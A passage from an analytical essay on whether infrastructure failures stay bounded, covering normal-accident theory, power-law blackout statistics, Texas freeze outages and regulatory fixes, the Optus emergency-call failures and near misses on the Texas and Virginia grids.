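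Perrow makes some concessions that support the case for bounded failures. He does not count the Chernobyl disaster as a normal accident, nor the 1984 chemical plant gas leak that killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, because people made large, avoidable mistakes in both. He also thinks that almost all systems that began as complex and tightly coupled have since become less so. And an accident needs further bad luck to become a catastrophe. The US government later counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years that could have been as deadly as Bhopal, but in each case some other condition for a catastrophe was missing, such as a large population nearby.

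The theory gives no rate for normal accidents, which makes it hard to test. In 1999 Perrow suggested that the Y2K bug, a fault in how older programs stored dates, could turn out to be a perfect example of a normal accident. Companies corrected their programs in time, and very little went wrong.

### High-reliability organisations

Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, at the University of California, Berkeley, studied organisations that ran dangerous, tightly coupled technology with very few accidents: air traffic control, grid control at the Californian utility PG&E, and flight operations on US Navy aircraft carriers. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) describes the carriers, on which the researchers had spent considerable time in port and at sea.

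An aircraft carrier's crew is young, and nearly all of it changes every 40 months or so. Although both facts seem likely to make the ship less reliable, the researchers think the turnover helps, because it requires constant training and keeps the crew from becoming complacent.

They also found a partial answer to Perrow's dilemma. The Navy has a steep hierarchy, but on the flight deck authority passes to whoever sees the problem. Even the lowest-ranking sailor who sees a danger there must stop flight operations without asking a superior, and is not punished for being wrong.

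People also check one another's work. Before each landing, four teams each set one braking engine by hand to suit the aircraft's weight, and as many as a dozen people around the ship listen for mistakes. Crews on the carrier *Enterprise* had made about a million of these settings with no recorded error that led to the loss of an aircraft. Experienced staff estimated that crews across the whole fleet had made six or seven serious errors in twenty years.

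This reliability takes time and money. When the Navy shortened one carrier's preparation by two weeks to save money, the risks to crew and equipment visibly increased. Air traffic controllers keep flights safe partly by spacing aircraft miles apart, and a busy operator may be tempted to use up that slack.

The Berkeley researchers chose these organisations because they had good records, so the study can't show whether the same practices would prevent accidents elsewhere. *Organizing for Reliability* adds that the original research covered subunits, such as flight operations, which may not represent the whole organisation. The *Enterprise* ran aground off San Diego during this period, and the researchers suspect that an overly demanding exercise was partly to blame. Similarly, PG&E's grid control impressed the researchers, but three decades later wildfire claims drove the company into bankruptcy.

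The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using accidents and near misses involving US nuclear weapons. This was a hard test for Perrow's theory, because no US nuclear weapon had exploded by accident, but Sagan still found that it fitted the evidence better. *Accidents, Normal* reports his findings that training was ineffective, that organisations often did not learn from accidents, and that some of the lessons they did draw were counterproductive. The interests of particular groups and pressure to get the job done took priority over safety.

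That summary is Perrow's own, so it is not neutral. The weapons also never exploded, which the high-reliability researchers could count as a success for the organisations in charge. Some safety engineers reject both theories. *Beyond Normal Accidents* credits Perrow with recognising the difficulties but calls his theory unnecessarily pessimistic about overcoming them.

### Twenty-two years of blackouts

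Blackout records make it possible to quantify the opposing view. *North American blackout time series statistics and implications for blackout risk* (Carreras, Newman and Dobson, 2016) analysed the large blackouts that companies reported to NERC from 1984 to 2006, 512 of which had figures for the power lost. The records are imperfect. NERC's database listed the western blackout of 10 August 1996 as zero megawatts, although it cut off 30,390 megawatts. The researchers corrected this figure and three others.

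They found a heavy tail. Above a certain size, the probability that a blackout is larger than *x* megawatts follows a power law:

P(size > x) ∝ x^(−α)

The exponent α determines how quickly blackouts become rarer as their size increases. For the western grid, the researchers estimate it at 0.98, give or take 0.10, for blackouts above 260 megawatts. For the eastern grid they estimate 0.82, though the power law fits those data poorly. Their estimate for North America as a whole is 1.16. *Complex systems analysis of series of blackouts* (Dobson, Carreras and colleagues, 2007) lists similar results from Sweden, Norway, New Zealand and China.

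With an exponent of 1, the probability that a blackout exceeds a given size halves when that size doubles. Half of the western blackouts above 260 megawatts would exceed 520, a quarter would exceed 1,040, and about 3% would exceed 10,000.

By contrast, risk analysts get an exponential distribution if they treat failures as independent. If half of the blackouts again exceeded 520 megawatts, but every further 260 megawatts halved the probability, only about one blackout in 190 billion would exceed 10,000 megawatts. The western grid had two blackouts that large within six weeks in the summer of 1996.

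The power law also affects how much harm comes from large blackouts. This table assumes an exponent of exactly 1 and counts only blackouts above 260 megawatts:

| Size of blackout (megawatts) | Share of blackouts | Average size in this range | Contribution to the overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 to 2,000 | 13% | 1,390 | 180 |
| 2,000 to 4,000 | 6.5% | 2,770 | 180 |
| 4,000 to 8,000 | 3.3% | 5,550 | 180 |
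| 8,000 to 16,000 | 1.6% | 11,090 | 180 |

When blackouts are grouped into size ranges that double at each step, each range has half as many blackouts as the one before, but they are twice as large, so every range adds the same expected loss. An operator that eliminated every blackout below 2,000 megawatts would not reduce the expected loss from larger ones.

Carreras and colleagues compare western blackouts above 1,000 megawatts with those between 100 and 1,000. If cost is proportional to the power lost, the larger blackouts account for nearly three times as much expected cost. If cost rises faster than the power lost because large blackouts last longer, the larger ones account for more than ten times as much. They consider the second estimate better but call both rough.

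A heavy tail also makes averages unreliable. The average western blackout above 100 megawatts was about 1,500 megawatts, but the researchers estimated that a single year's average would come within 500 megawatts of that figure only 15% of the time. Even a ten-year average would do so only slightly more than half the time. A quiet decade is therefore weak evidence that a grid has become safer. Many organisations exclude extreme events from their reliability figures, as Ofgem does when it calculates penalties, so those figures contain almost no information about the tail.

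The data do not include the largest possible blackouts. North America has several *interconnections*, which are grids whose generators all run in step, and none of the large ones has blacked out completely. Carreras and colleagues say it is unclear whether such a blackout is just rare enough not to have happened yet or is extremely unlikely. The power law is well supported for blackouts of up to tens of thousands of megawatts, but applying it to larger ones is a guess.

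### Why a grid might drift towards its limit

The sizes of cascades should follow a power law if each failure causes, on average, about one more. If that average, λ, is below 1, a cascade that starts with one failure has an average total of 1/(1 − λ) failures, which is 2 when λ is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. If λ is above 1, a cascade may grow until there is nothing left in the grid to fail. The boundary at λ = 1 is called the *critical point*.

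Heavier loading raises λ, because each failure shifts more load onto components with less spare capacity. Dobson and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model of 1,000 components. When the components carry an average of 60% of their limit, large cascades are extremely rare. At 80%, cascade sizes follow a power law. At 90%, a small disturbance has an 80% chance of making all 1,000 fail.

Nobody would deliberately run a grid at the critical point, but the researchers argue that ordinary growth and repair could bring it there. They tested this with the OPA model, named after the institutions that developed it (Oak Ridge National Laboratory, the research centre PSERC and the University of Alaska). The program repeats these steps many thousands of times:

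1. It raises demand everywhere by a tiny fixed percentage.
2. It makes lines fail at random.
3. It adjusts the power stations to serve everyone within the limits of the remaining lines, and cuts off customers only if it has to.
4. It gives each overloaded line a fixed chance of failing. If any fail, it adjusts the power stations again, and it continues until no more lines fail.
5. If customers lost power, it slightly raises the limits of the lines involved. It also adds generating capacity when the reserve runs low.

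When the grid has plenty of spare capacity, there are few blackouts, so the program upgrades few lines and growing demand uses up the spare capacity. Blackouts then become more frequent, and the resulting upgrades relieve the overloaded grid. In one run, the average loading settled at about 70% of the lines' limits. The sizes of the simulated blackouts followed a power law close to the one in the NERC data. Physicists call this *self-organised criticality*, because the system reaches the critical point without anyone steering it.

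If real grids behave this way, the argument that operators learn from failures has a serious gap. Operators would harden the grid after each blackout, but growing demand would then use up the improvement.

The researchers also simulated better control rooms on a standard 118-node test network by preventing overloaded lines from failing whenever there were fewer than ten. Small blackouts became rarer, but once the grid had readjusted, large ones were more common than before. Dobson and colleagues compare this to forest fires, where putting out every small fire lets brush build up, so a fire that does escape is more likely to be huge.

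The model leaves out an important practice. Real planners follow the N-1 rule and strengthen lines without waiting for a blackout. Po, Yeung and colleagues (2018), in *Evolving Powergrids in Self-Organized Criticality*, built a simpler model with the same drift towards the critical point, then added upgrades to heavily loaded lines before those lines failed. With enough of these early upgrades, the grid moved away from the critical point and large blackouts became rare. The grid could also operate with less added capacity in total, because the upgrades were spread more evenly.

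The drift also needs growing demand. Dobson and colleagues assumed growth of about 2% a year, but US electricity demand was nearly flat from about 2007 to 2020. Dobson and colleagues also say that how close real grids are to this equilibrium is an open question. The OPA result is therefore best read as a warning that preventing small failures can make large ones more likely, and as weak evidence that this is happening on real grids.

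### Other explanations of the tail

Blackout sizes can have a heavy tail even if the grid is not near its critical point. In *Emergence of scale-free blackout sizes in power grids*, Nesti, Sloothaak and Zwart (2020) attribute the tail to city sizes, which also follow a power law. When a cascade splits a grid into islands, some islands have too little power, and the shortage in each depends mostly on its largest city. A shortage in an island with a city of five million can easily leave a million people without power, which cannot happen in an island with only small towns.

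The power-law exponent for US city sizes is very similar to the exponent for the number of people affected by US blackouts. Giving simulated cities sizes without a heavy tail also removed the heavy tail in blackout sizes. In a model of the German grid, a single split accounted for 90% or more of blackouts, which doesn't look like a long chain of small failures. But that grid was too small to produce a power law, so the simulation supports the proposed mechanism more than the exponent.

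The exponent used for city sizes is 1.37, well above the western grid's 0.98. At 1.37, each doubling in size adds only about 77% as much expected loss as the one before, so very large blackouts contribute less to the total.

Under this explanation, stronger lines would make large blackouts somewhat rarer but would not change the exponent, because they don't change the sizes of cities. Nesti and colleagues therefore suggest that local generators and batteries, which help customers get through a blackout, may be a better investment than grid upgrades. *Improving power-grid systems via topological changes* (Ódor, Papp and colleagues, 2023) gives another reason for caution about upgrades. In its simulations of the European grid, extra lines could make cascades smaller under some conditions and larger under others.

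In some other models, most cascades are either very small or very large, with few in between. Kornbluth, Cwilich and colleagues (2020), in *Distribution of blackouts in the power grid*, removed two random lines at a time from simulated grids that met the N-1 rule. In about 97% of trials, no other line became overloaded. But in their model of the western US grid, a cascade that did start had a good chance of becoming large. The largest ones typically took out about 40% of the lines if all overloaded lines failed at once, and about 6% if they failed one by one, so that power could be rerouted after each failure. When the researchers instead gave every line enough capacity for about twice its normal load, mid-sized cascades also occurred, and their sizes followed a power law.

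In these models, the N-1 rule makes cascades rarer but does not reliably keep them small. If real grids behaved this way, a long record of small blackouts would offer little reassurance, because it would contain almost no information about large ones. North America has had many blackouts of intermediate size, which is evidence against a strict split between small blackouts and near-total collapses. But the record cannot rule out an extra cluster of near-total collapses at the top of the range, where there are no data.

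### How large and how long

People who expect failures to stay bounded can accept the heavy tail and still deny that it leads to catastrophe. Their best reply is that a blackout cannot be larger than the grid. The whole western grid carries about 150,000 megawatts, only five times what it lost in August 1996, so a blackout could double in size little more than twice from that level. With an exponent of 1, including those larger blackouts would raise the expected loss per blackout by about a third.

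The cap on blackout size is real but high. Between 1984 and 2006, the western grid had 102 blackouts above 260 megawatts, between four and five a year. If the power law held all the way up, a blackout of more than half the grid would happen about once every 60 years on average. The western grid has existed for roughly that long, so the absence of such a blackout is only weak evidence that the power law fails at that size.

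The second part of the reply is that blackout sizes in megawatts can have a heavy tail without durations having one too. Nesti and colleagues cite data from Hines and colleagues in which the frequency of blackouts falls much faster with duration than with size, as one would expect when most equipment survives.

Larger blackouts tend to last longer. In the NERC data, Carreras and colleagues find that the duration of large blackouts rises roughly with the 0.69 power of their size, but they use a power of 0.5 to be cautious because the duration records are poor. Under these two powers, a blackout twice as large would last 40% to 60% longer. The August 1996 blackout lasted up to nine hours, so a blackout of the entire western grid would last 20 to 27 hours. That would be a disaster for many people, but it is far shorter than the weeks-long outages that planners worry about most.

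This estimate is probably too low because it comes from blackouts in which part of the grid kept running and could help restart the rest. If a whole interconnection went dark, staff would have to rely mainly on black starts.

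## Whether major incidents have led to lasting improvements

The fourth premise is that major incidents lead to lasting improvements, or hardening. Operators and regulators announce changes after almost every large failure, so the announcements are weak evidence of hardening. A better test is whether investigators recommended a fix, operators adopted and maintained it, and it worked when the same stress returned.

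Often nobody can tell whether improvements made after an incident have lasted, because the same stress does not return for decades. Winter storms in the United States are the best exception, because severe cold has hit many of the same power stations repeatedly and investigators have measured the damage each time.

### Texas in 1989, 2011 and 2021

Cold can stop a power station simply by freezing a sensing line, the thin pipe of nearly still fluid through which many instruments read pressure or water level. The instrument then gives a false reading, and the control system may shut the station down. Owners can prevent this with insulation, heating cables and shelter from the wind, all of which engineers have understood for decades.

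After a freeze in December 1989 caused blackouts in Texas, the state regulator recommended that generators be protected against freezing. The measures were voluntary, and over the years many companies let them lapse. Another freeze caused blackouts in February 2011, and FERC and NERC found that many of the generators that failed had also failed in 1989. They also recommended freeze protection, but no rule required it. ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, could visit power stations and give advice but could not order repairs.

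The cold in February 2021 was worse than in 2011, and the unplanned outages were more than four times as large. FERC and NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021) reports that 1,045 generating units in Texas and the south-central states broke down, cut their output or failed to start, many of them more than once. For over two days, about 34,000 megawatts of generating capacity were unavailable in Texas, equal to nearly half of the state's record winter demand. Grid operators cut power to customers to save a grid that was minutes from collapse. More than 4.5 million people in Texas lost power, some for as long as four days, and at least 210 people died.

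The colder weather explains only part of the increase. Investigators found that about four in five of the freezing failures happened at temperatures above the lowest the owner had said the unit could withstand.

Investigators recommended the right fix after each of two expensive blackouts, but it did not last. Customers bore most of the cost of the blackouts, so generating companies had only a weak incentive to prevent another, as the company in the Heathrow case did.

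### Four periods of severe cold

Texas began requiring freeze protection in 2021. By October 2025, ERCOT had carried out 4,079 inspections, about two-thirds of them at generating sites, according to Power Magazine's *Five Winters After Uri*. The first federal standard took effect in April 2023.

This table compares four periods of severe cold. The load cut includes only customers whom staff disconnected because generation was short, not those who lost power when ice brought down local lines.

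| Period | Peak generation lost (megawatts) | Load cut (megawatts) | Area covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | 61,305 | 23,418 | Texas and the south-central states |
| December 2022 | 90,500 | 5,400 | Part of the eastern grid |
| January 2025 | 71,022 | None | Most of the eastern grid, and Texas |
| January and February 2026 | Similar to January 2025 | None | Much of the eastern two-thirds of the country |

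The figures for the first three periods come from FERC and NERC's *January 2025 Arctic Events* (2025). In September 2026, FERC described the latest outages as comparable in size to those of January 2025.

Staff cut off less load in 2022 than in 2021, and none in the two later periods. The areas differ, but for the eastern grid this strengthens the case for improvement, because it lost 57,396 megawatts in January 2025, far less than in 2022, even though the 2025 figure covers more of the grid.

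The 2022 storm came before the federal standard took effect, so it is not evidence against that standard. Texas already had its own rule in force and did not cut off power to any customers during the storm. The power cuts were in the Southeast, where power stations had no such rule. But temperatures also fell faster there than in Texas, so the comparison is at most weak evidence that the Texas rule helped.

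Comparing Texas in 2025 with Texas in 2021 is fairer. Its peak loss of generation fell by almost 60%, from 34,290 megawatts in 2021 to 13,990 in January 2025. Freezing caused 44% of outages across the affected region in 2021, more than any other cause. In January 2025 it caused 18% of the outages whose cause investigators knew, but they knew the cause of fewer than half. Better freeze protection could explain these declines, but so could milder weather.

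The weather in January 2025 was milder than in the earlier storms in the respects that matter most. Texas weather stations stayed at or below freezing for an average of 6.4 days in a row in February 2021, compared with an average of 1.7 days in the longest of the January 2025 storms. In the Southeast, the temperature dropped by about 20°C within 12 hours in December 2022 and by about 10°C in January 2025. FERC and NERC, which compared the storms, say that this is "not an exact comparison".

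### How much of a test was 2026?

Grid operators did not cut off any customers for lack of generation in early 2026, but they declared 26 energy emergencies, two at the highest level, according to *Testimony of James B. Robb* (Robb, 2026). Robb, who heads NERC, called the January storm a near miss and warned that a larger, colder or longer one could have ended very differently. About a million people still lost power because ice brought down trees and local lines.

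Texas itself did well. ERCOT's *Winter Storm Fern* (2026) reports no energy emergency there and no appeals to save electricity. It also reports that demand was lower than forecast, partly because cloud cover kept some areas slightly warmer and partly because schools and businesses closed. Robb says the same of the storm in general.

Further north, the winter was cold enough to be a real test. New England had its coldest winter in 20 years, according to ISO New England's *Winter 2025/2026 recap* (2026). The mid-Atlantic had its worst sustained cold since the 1990s, though late January was warmer than expected, according to Cape Gazette's *PJM* (2026).

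Operators also had unusual help from the federal government. The Secretary of Energy issued 20 emergency orders, some of which let power stations exceed their pollution limits or local organisations run their own backup generators. More than 100 organisations ran their generators, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department prevented blackouts, saved American lives during winter storms*. The title overstates what anyone can know, because nobody can observe the same storm without the orders. But ISO New England, which runs the region's grid, also says it needed an order to keep the system reliable, and Robb reports that PJM and other operators found the extra generation significant.

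The orders to keep old coal stations open are more controversial, and some state and utility officials told Newsday that they were unnecessary and only raised bills. The more these orders contributed to the good result, the less of it operators can credit to hardening. The orders' contribution may not last, because emergency orders lapse and a future government may not issue new ones.

Some of the improvement came from better operation rather than freeze protection. In January 2025, batteries supplied as much as 3,800 megawatts in Texas, and PJM sent 7,650 megawatts to its neighbours while meeting its own record winter demand. Transfers between regions helped again in 2026, according to *Unplanned power plant outages fell sharply during 2025/26 winter storms* (Howland, 2026). Forecasts have also improved, with the worst underestimate of the next day's demand falling from 12.5% in December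 2022 to 9.2% in January 2025. These changes also harden the grid, but some may not last. The body that coordinates much of the south-eastern grid credits its better forecasts mainly to its staff's experience, which it will lose when they leave.

Overall, the evidence suggests that mandatory freeze protection has reduced failures, at least in Texas, but nobody has separated its effect from the effects of weather, batteries and emergency orders. FERC and NERC are also judging the results of rules they wrote and approved.

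Owners' reports of their readiness are weaker evidence. In NERC's *2025 Cold Weather Data Collection and Analysis Informational Filing* (2025), owners report that 99% of winter generating capacity can run at the extreme cold temperature calculated for its site. Yet the rate of unplanned outages in the winter of 2024–25 was "consistent with historical performance". Owners' stated limits were badly wrong in 2021, so inspections and actual cold are better tests than a survey. Walton's *Most generators prepared for extreme cold, but risks remain* (2026) reports that in November 2026 NERC again found most generators prepared, but Robb still saw "serious reliability risks" for the winter.

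### What the current standard requires, and by when

FERC approved the third version of the federal standard in September 2025. The text of its order in the Federal Register (2025) gives most of these deadlines:

| Date or time limit | What must happen |
|---|---|
| 1 October 2025 | The current version takes effect |
| Before the first December after a freeze | The owner fixes a unit that failed because of freezing |
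| Within 24 months of a review, and at most 36 months after the freeze | The owner fixes similar weaknesses in its other units |
| 24 months | The owner repairs freeze protection that already exists but is inadequate |
| 48 months | The owner adds freeze protection where there was none |
| 1 October 2027 | Units that start commercial operation from this date must work in extreme cold from their first day |
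| October 2026 to October 2034 | NERC reports to FERC every two years on how the standard is working |

Texas RE (2025) also lists 1 October 2029 as the compliance date for the requirement on calculating each unit's extreme cold temperature.

An owner that began a 48-month plan in October 2025 would finish more than eight years after the 2021 storm. FERC has worried that such time limits are too long, noting that the industry has known since at least 2011 that it needs to prepare for cold. NERC replied that owners with many power stations cannot upgrade them all at once.

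Owners can also apply for exemptions, for instance if the cost of complying would make them close a unit early. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, objected that regulators cannot judge such claims objectively. FERC kept the exemptions but required that each one be approved, then reviewed at least every three years. In the 2025 survey, owners claimed exemptions for about 4% of capacity. Most of this was wind and solar, whose owners said they could not buy a remedy for ice on blades or snow on panels.

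The standard's definition of extreme cold limits the protection it provides. Each site's limit is the temperature that only 0.2% of hours in December, January and February since 2000 have fallen below, which is a little over four hours in an average winter. But Power Magazine reports that in December 2022, the temperature in Knoxville, Tennessee, was below the limit for about 25 hours in a single storm, as many as in nearly six average winters. A unit can therefore comply fully and still freeze in a severe storm.

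Freeze protection for gas wells and pipelines is also still voluntary in most of North America, even though fuel problems caused 31% of the outages in 2021 and 23% of those with a known cause in January 2025. Regulators have dealt with one part of the fuel problem. In 2021, staff who were cutting off customers also cut power to gas facilities, which then could not supply the power stations. A federal standard now requires plans for such cuts to prioritize keeping power on at critical gas sites.

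Some owners have gone further by removing the part that freezes. Oglethorpe Power, a utility in Georgia, replaced the water-level sensing lines at three of its turbines with radar, which doesn't need a water-filled pipe. This kind of fix lasts better than a practice that someone has to repeat every autumn. After 2021 many power stations put up plastic sheeting against the wind, but it tore, and several have since built permanent enclosures.

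### The blackout of 2003 and mandatory standards

The 2003 blackout began in Ohio, where three high-voltage lines sagged into overgrown trees and tripped within 40 minutes of one another. The alarm software at FirstEnergy, the utility responsible, had failed without warning earlier that afternoon, so operators did not know how weak their grid had become. A fourth large line then tripped from overload, and within minutes the outages had spread far beyond Ohio.

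A joint US and Canadian task force on the 2003 blackout found that FirstEnergy had broken several of NERC's standards, which were voluntary at the time, so NERC could not fine anyone. Trees had also helped start the western blackouts of 1996. Investigators recommended better trimming afterward, but as in Texas, the advice did not prevent a repeat. The task force's first recommendation was to make the standards enforceable. Congress passed the necessary law in 2005, and the standards became binding in 2007.

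*Large blackouts in North America* (Hines, Apt and Talukdar, 2009) found that large blackouts did not become less frequent between 1984 and 2006, even after allowing for growth in demand and population. This suggests that the voluntary system's failings were not limited to the worst case, which the investigators had examined. The paper used NERC's records and concentrated on large blackouts because companies had reported small ones unevenly.

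This is some of the strongest evidence against the fourth premise. Computers, relays and communications all improved over those 23 years, and operators had several major blackouts to learn from. Growing demand may have offset the improvements, as in the OPA model, or better reporting may have hidden some progress. The data end in 2006, the year before the standards became binding, so the study is evidence that voluntary learning did not make large blackouts rarer, but it can't show whether the binding standards did.

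By extending the power law, the study's researchers also estimated that a once-in-a-century blackout in North America would cut off about 186,000 megawatts, roughly three times the loss in 2003. They found no significant correlation between a blackout's size and its duration. This finding fits the view that failures stay bounded better than the estimate by Carreras and colleagues, who found that among large blackouts, the bigger ones last longer.

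The absence of another blackout on the scale of 2003 is weak evidence that the reforms worked. North America had two blackouts that cut off at least 30 million people, in 1965 and 2003, 38 years apart. Even if the yearly chance had stayed at one in 38, there would be about a 54% chance of having no such blackout in the 23 years since 2003.

### What the reforms fixed and what they did not

The rule on trees seems to have worked. Utilities must inspect the land under their most important lines every year and report any line that fails because a tree has grown into it. NERC now counts only a few such failures a year. This is about the easiest kind of hardening to keep up, because trees grow every year and inspectors can see them.

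Making sure that staff know the state of the grid has proved harder. In September 2011, four years after the standards became binding, a cascading failure cut power to about 2.7 million customers in southern California, Arizona and Mexico. Investigators found that operators could not see enough of their neighbours' grids, a weakness that the 2003 task force had also identified. In the Wyoming failure of November 2025, PacifiCorp's software gave no warning because nobody had turned on its low-voltage alarms. Most operators now have far better tools than FirstEnergy had, but it is easier for an auditor to confirm that software exists than to confirm that it will alert the right person when something goes wrong.

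The evidence in NERC's annual reports is also mixed. The *2025 State of Reliability* (2025) found that outages on high-voltage lines were becoming shorter and less severe. Hurricane Helene caused a record number of these outages in 2024, but the high-voltage system recovered in half the average time for earlier hurricanes in the same category. These figures measure actual performance, so they are better evidence than a count of new rules.

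Power stations have become less reliable. Unplanned outages and breakdowns made 9.2% of conventional generating capacity unavailable in 2025, a rate that had rarely exceeded 8% before, according to Utility Dive's summary of the 2026 report. Coal and gas stations caused most of the increase. Most large coal units are more than 40 years old and were not designed to start and stop as often as they now do. Owners who plan to close a station soon also have little reason to renew it. So equipment can become less reliable for other reasons even as the industry hardens it against cold. NERC's *North American bulk power system performed reliably in 2025* says that the grid as a whole worked reliably that year, but that new risks are reducing "the margin for error".

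### Optus failed on emergency calls twice

Even when a regulator enforces a fix, it can fail to prevent the next failure, as happened at the Australian telephone company Optus. On 8 November 2023, a flood of routing information from another network caused about 90 of its routers to disconnect themselves. More than ten million customers lost service, most of them for much of the day, and 2,145 people could not get through to Triple Zero, the emergency number.

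In the Optus outage, as in the Rogers outage the year before, phones stayed connected to masts that had lost contact with the rest of the network, instead of switching to another company's network for emergency calls. The communications regulator fined Optus more than A$12 million. The government accepted all 18 recommendations from a government review, including making masts stop transmitting if they lose their connection to the core network and appointing an official to oversee the whole emergency-call system.

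On 18 September 2025, Optus staff and a contractor departed from the normal procedure while upgrading a firewall, and emergency calls began to fail across South Australia, Western Australia, the Northern Territory and part of New South Wales. Ordinary calls still worked, so the company's monitoring did not raise an alarm. Some customers reported the problem to its call centre, but staff there did not pass on the warnings in time. The failure lasted about 14 hours, and about 455 emergency calls did not get through. Officials linked at least two deaths to the outage.

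Delay is part of the explanation. Some of the new rules on masts were not due to take effect until November 2025, and parliament did not give legal powers to the oversight official until October, after the second failure. But the rule on masts would probably not have helped much, because it applies when a mast loses its connection to the core network, and in 2025 the masts were still connected. The review had prepared Optus for a repeat of 2023, when everything failed at once, but in 2025 the company lost one vital function while everything else worked.

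Judged by the four questions, the Optus reforms do well on recommendation and poorly on speed. We can't say whether they would have worked against the original fault, because it has not returned. The same is true of most fixes in computing and telephone networks, including Cloudflare's and CrowdStrike's, because software companies rarely meet the same bug twice, unlike grid companies, which face winter every year.

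### How organisations learn and then forget

In *Failing to Learn?* (2010), Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai used rocket launches from 1957 onwards to test whether organisations learn lasting lessons from failure. They chose rockets because each launch either reaches orbit or does not, and the public record covers nearly every attempt. They estimated how an organisation's earlier successes and failures affected its chance of failing on the next launch.

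Launch organisations improved more after failures than after successes, and learned more from large failures than small ones. Lessons faded with time, but those from failure faded more slowly. This supports the fourth premise, but the support is limited because launch organisations fail often enough to practise learning, whereas a grid company may have one national blackout in a generation.

In *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting* (2015), Pamela Haunschild, Francisco Polidoro and David Chandler tracked how much attention drug companies gave to safety compared with other goals, such as developing new drugs. Companies shifted their attention towards safety after a serious error. As time passed, they shifted it back, and the risk of another serious error grew.

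If infrastructure companies behave like this, a long period without disasters weakens their protection, because each quiet year makes the spending harder to defend and the people who remember the last disaster retire. Texas fits this pattern well, with gaps of 21 years and then ten between its freezes. However, neither study looked at power or telephone companies, and a drug company can change its priorities faster than a utility can change its equipment.

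### When hardening lasts

A binding rule helps because it applies whether or not managers still remember the disaster. But compliance can lapse, so someone has to check it. ERCOT planned at least 450 inspections for the winter of 2025–26. At the federal level, according to Texas RE's *EOP-012 Update*, its reviews may now cover the requirement to install freeze protection itself.

Inspectors, in turn, learn what to look for from small failures. In February 2025, two large transformers in Texas tripped because of problems with their oil-level readings. One was actually low on oil, and nobody had acted on its alarm the day before. The part that failed was not on the station's list of components critical in cold weather. ERCOT now tells owners to add such parts to their lists and to send the alarms to staff who can respond. Nobody would have found the omission without another cold spell. When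 a stress returns every few years, the rules keep getting corrected and spending on them stays easy to justify.

The fourth premise is therefore most convincing for familiar stresses, such as cold weather and growing trees, that are covered by enforced rules. It is much weaker for failures that take a new form each time, as software failures often do. It does not apply to kinds of failure that have not happened yet, including some that AI adoption could cause. Regulators can act before a disaster, but their response to data centres disconnecting all at once has been slow even after several warnings.

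Even in Texas, it is still unclear whether operators will keep up the fixes. The compulsory rules have been in force for five winters, several of them severe enough to keep attention on the risk. By contrast, operators had ten years to let the voluntary advice of 2011 lapse before cold weather exposed the problem.

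## Near misses and what they say about the margin

Very large failures are too rare to show whether hardening works, but near misses are more common. In a near miss, containment held, but a small change in conditions would have produced a much larger failure. People who expect failures to stay bounded can point out that the last defence worked, while their opponents can reply that no other defence was left.

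The number of near misses alone can't show how large the safety margin is. Suppose a grid has had five in twenty years, or one every four years. If its last defence works nine times out of ten, a catastrophe should happen about once in 40 years. If it works 999 times out of a thousand, a catastrophe should happen about once in 4,000 years. But even the weaker defence has a 59% chance of holding five times in a row, so the record barely helps us tell which defence the grid has. It helps more to know why each near miss ended well, because good design and trained staff are more likely than luck to be there next time.

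### Texas, 15 February 2021

During the February 2021 freeze, power stations in Texas failed faster than ERCOT's control-room staff could cut demand. Many Texas generators have relays that disconnect them if the frequency, normally 60 hertz, stays below 59.4 for nine minutes. NERC's *February 2021 Cold Weather Report* gives this sequence:

| Time (a.m.) | What happened | Total cuts ordered (megawatts) |
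|---|---|---|
| 1:20 | Staff order the first cut, of 1,000 megawatts | 1,000 |
| 1:45 | Frequency is down to 59.82 hertz, and staff order 1,000 more | 2,000 |
| 1:50 | Frequency is down to 59.50, and staff order 3,000 more | 5,000 |
| 1:51 | Frequency falls below 59.4, and the nine minutes begin | 5,000 |
| 1:54 | Frequency reaches its lowest point, 59.304 | 5,000 |
| 1:55 | Staff order 3,500 more, and frequency rises above 59.4 | 8,500 |
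| 2:00 | Staff order 2,000 more | 10,500 |
| 2:02 | Frequency passes 60 | 10,500 |

The frequency was below 59.4 hertz for 4 minutes and 23 seconds, which left 4 minutes and 37 seconds of the nine-minute limit. Community Impact (2021) reported that ERCOT's chief executive, Bill Magness, described the countdown to his board nine days later, and the grid became known as having been "4 minutes and 37 seconds" from collapse. Magness (2021) was more careful in his written answer to Congress, *Response to Post-Hearing Questions*, where he wrote that staff had that long to correct the frequency and that a grid-wide blackout "could have" followed if they had not.

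At nine minutes, the relays would have disconnected about 17,000 megawatts, more than a quarter of the generation still running. That would have triggered automatic load shedding. Texas must keep at least 25% of demand available for shedding, or about 15,400 megawatts at that moment, so in theory the cuts would nearly have matched the loss. Magness doubted that they would have stopped a collapse on such a strained grid. NERC also warns that sudden cuts can push voltage or frequency too high and trip more generators, and says that only a detailed simulation could show how far the blackout would have spread.

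The margin before automatic load shedding was even thinner. Load shedding starts at 59.3 hertz, just 0.004 hertz below the lowest frequency that night. Half an hour earlier, the failure of a single 23-megawatt unit had lowered the frequency by that much.

Staff deserve most of the credit. T&D World's *When Minutes Are Critical* attributes about 6,500 megawatts of cuts to automatic relays, but that figure equals the total of the two manual orders at 1:50 and 1:55. NERC counts only 276 megawatts of automatic cuts, by relays that acted slightly early. Staff had time to act only because the design included a nine-minute delay. They were also lucky that no very large unit failed during those minutes.

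Magness expected that a grid collapse would have left everyone without power for several days to several weeks in freezing weather. Texas had 13 units that could perform a black start, and six of them had outages during the storm, according to T&D World.

### Virginia, 22 July 2026

The Virginia event began with badly tightened bolts. A connection on a 230-kilovolt line overheated, and at 7:56 a.m. a conductor pulled free. Relays disconnected the line within a few hundredths of a second, then reconnected it several times, as designed, in case the fault had gone. Each reconnection caused another brief dip in voltage.

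Nearby data centres responded by switching to their own backup power. *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026), a presentation to members of the grid operator PJM, includes the local utility's timeline. The first 2,970 megawatts of demand left the grid within half a minute. This raised the voltage, and 67 seconds later another 1,099 megawatts left. PJM puts the total lower, at about 3,800 megawatts, nearly 4% of its demand at the time.

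The frequency peaked at 60.092 hertz. PJM's staff turned down power stations and brought the imbalance back within limits in nine minutes; the rules allow 30. Automatic switches and staff lowered the voltage, and the data centres returned within half an hour.

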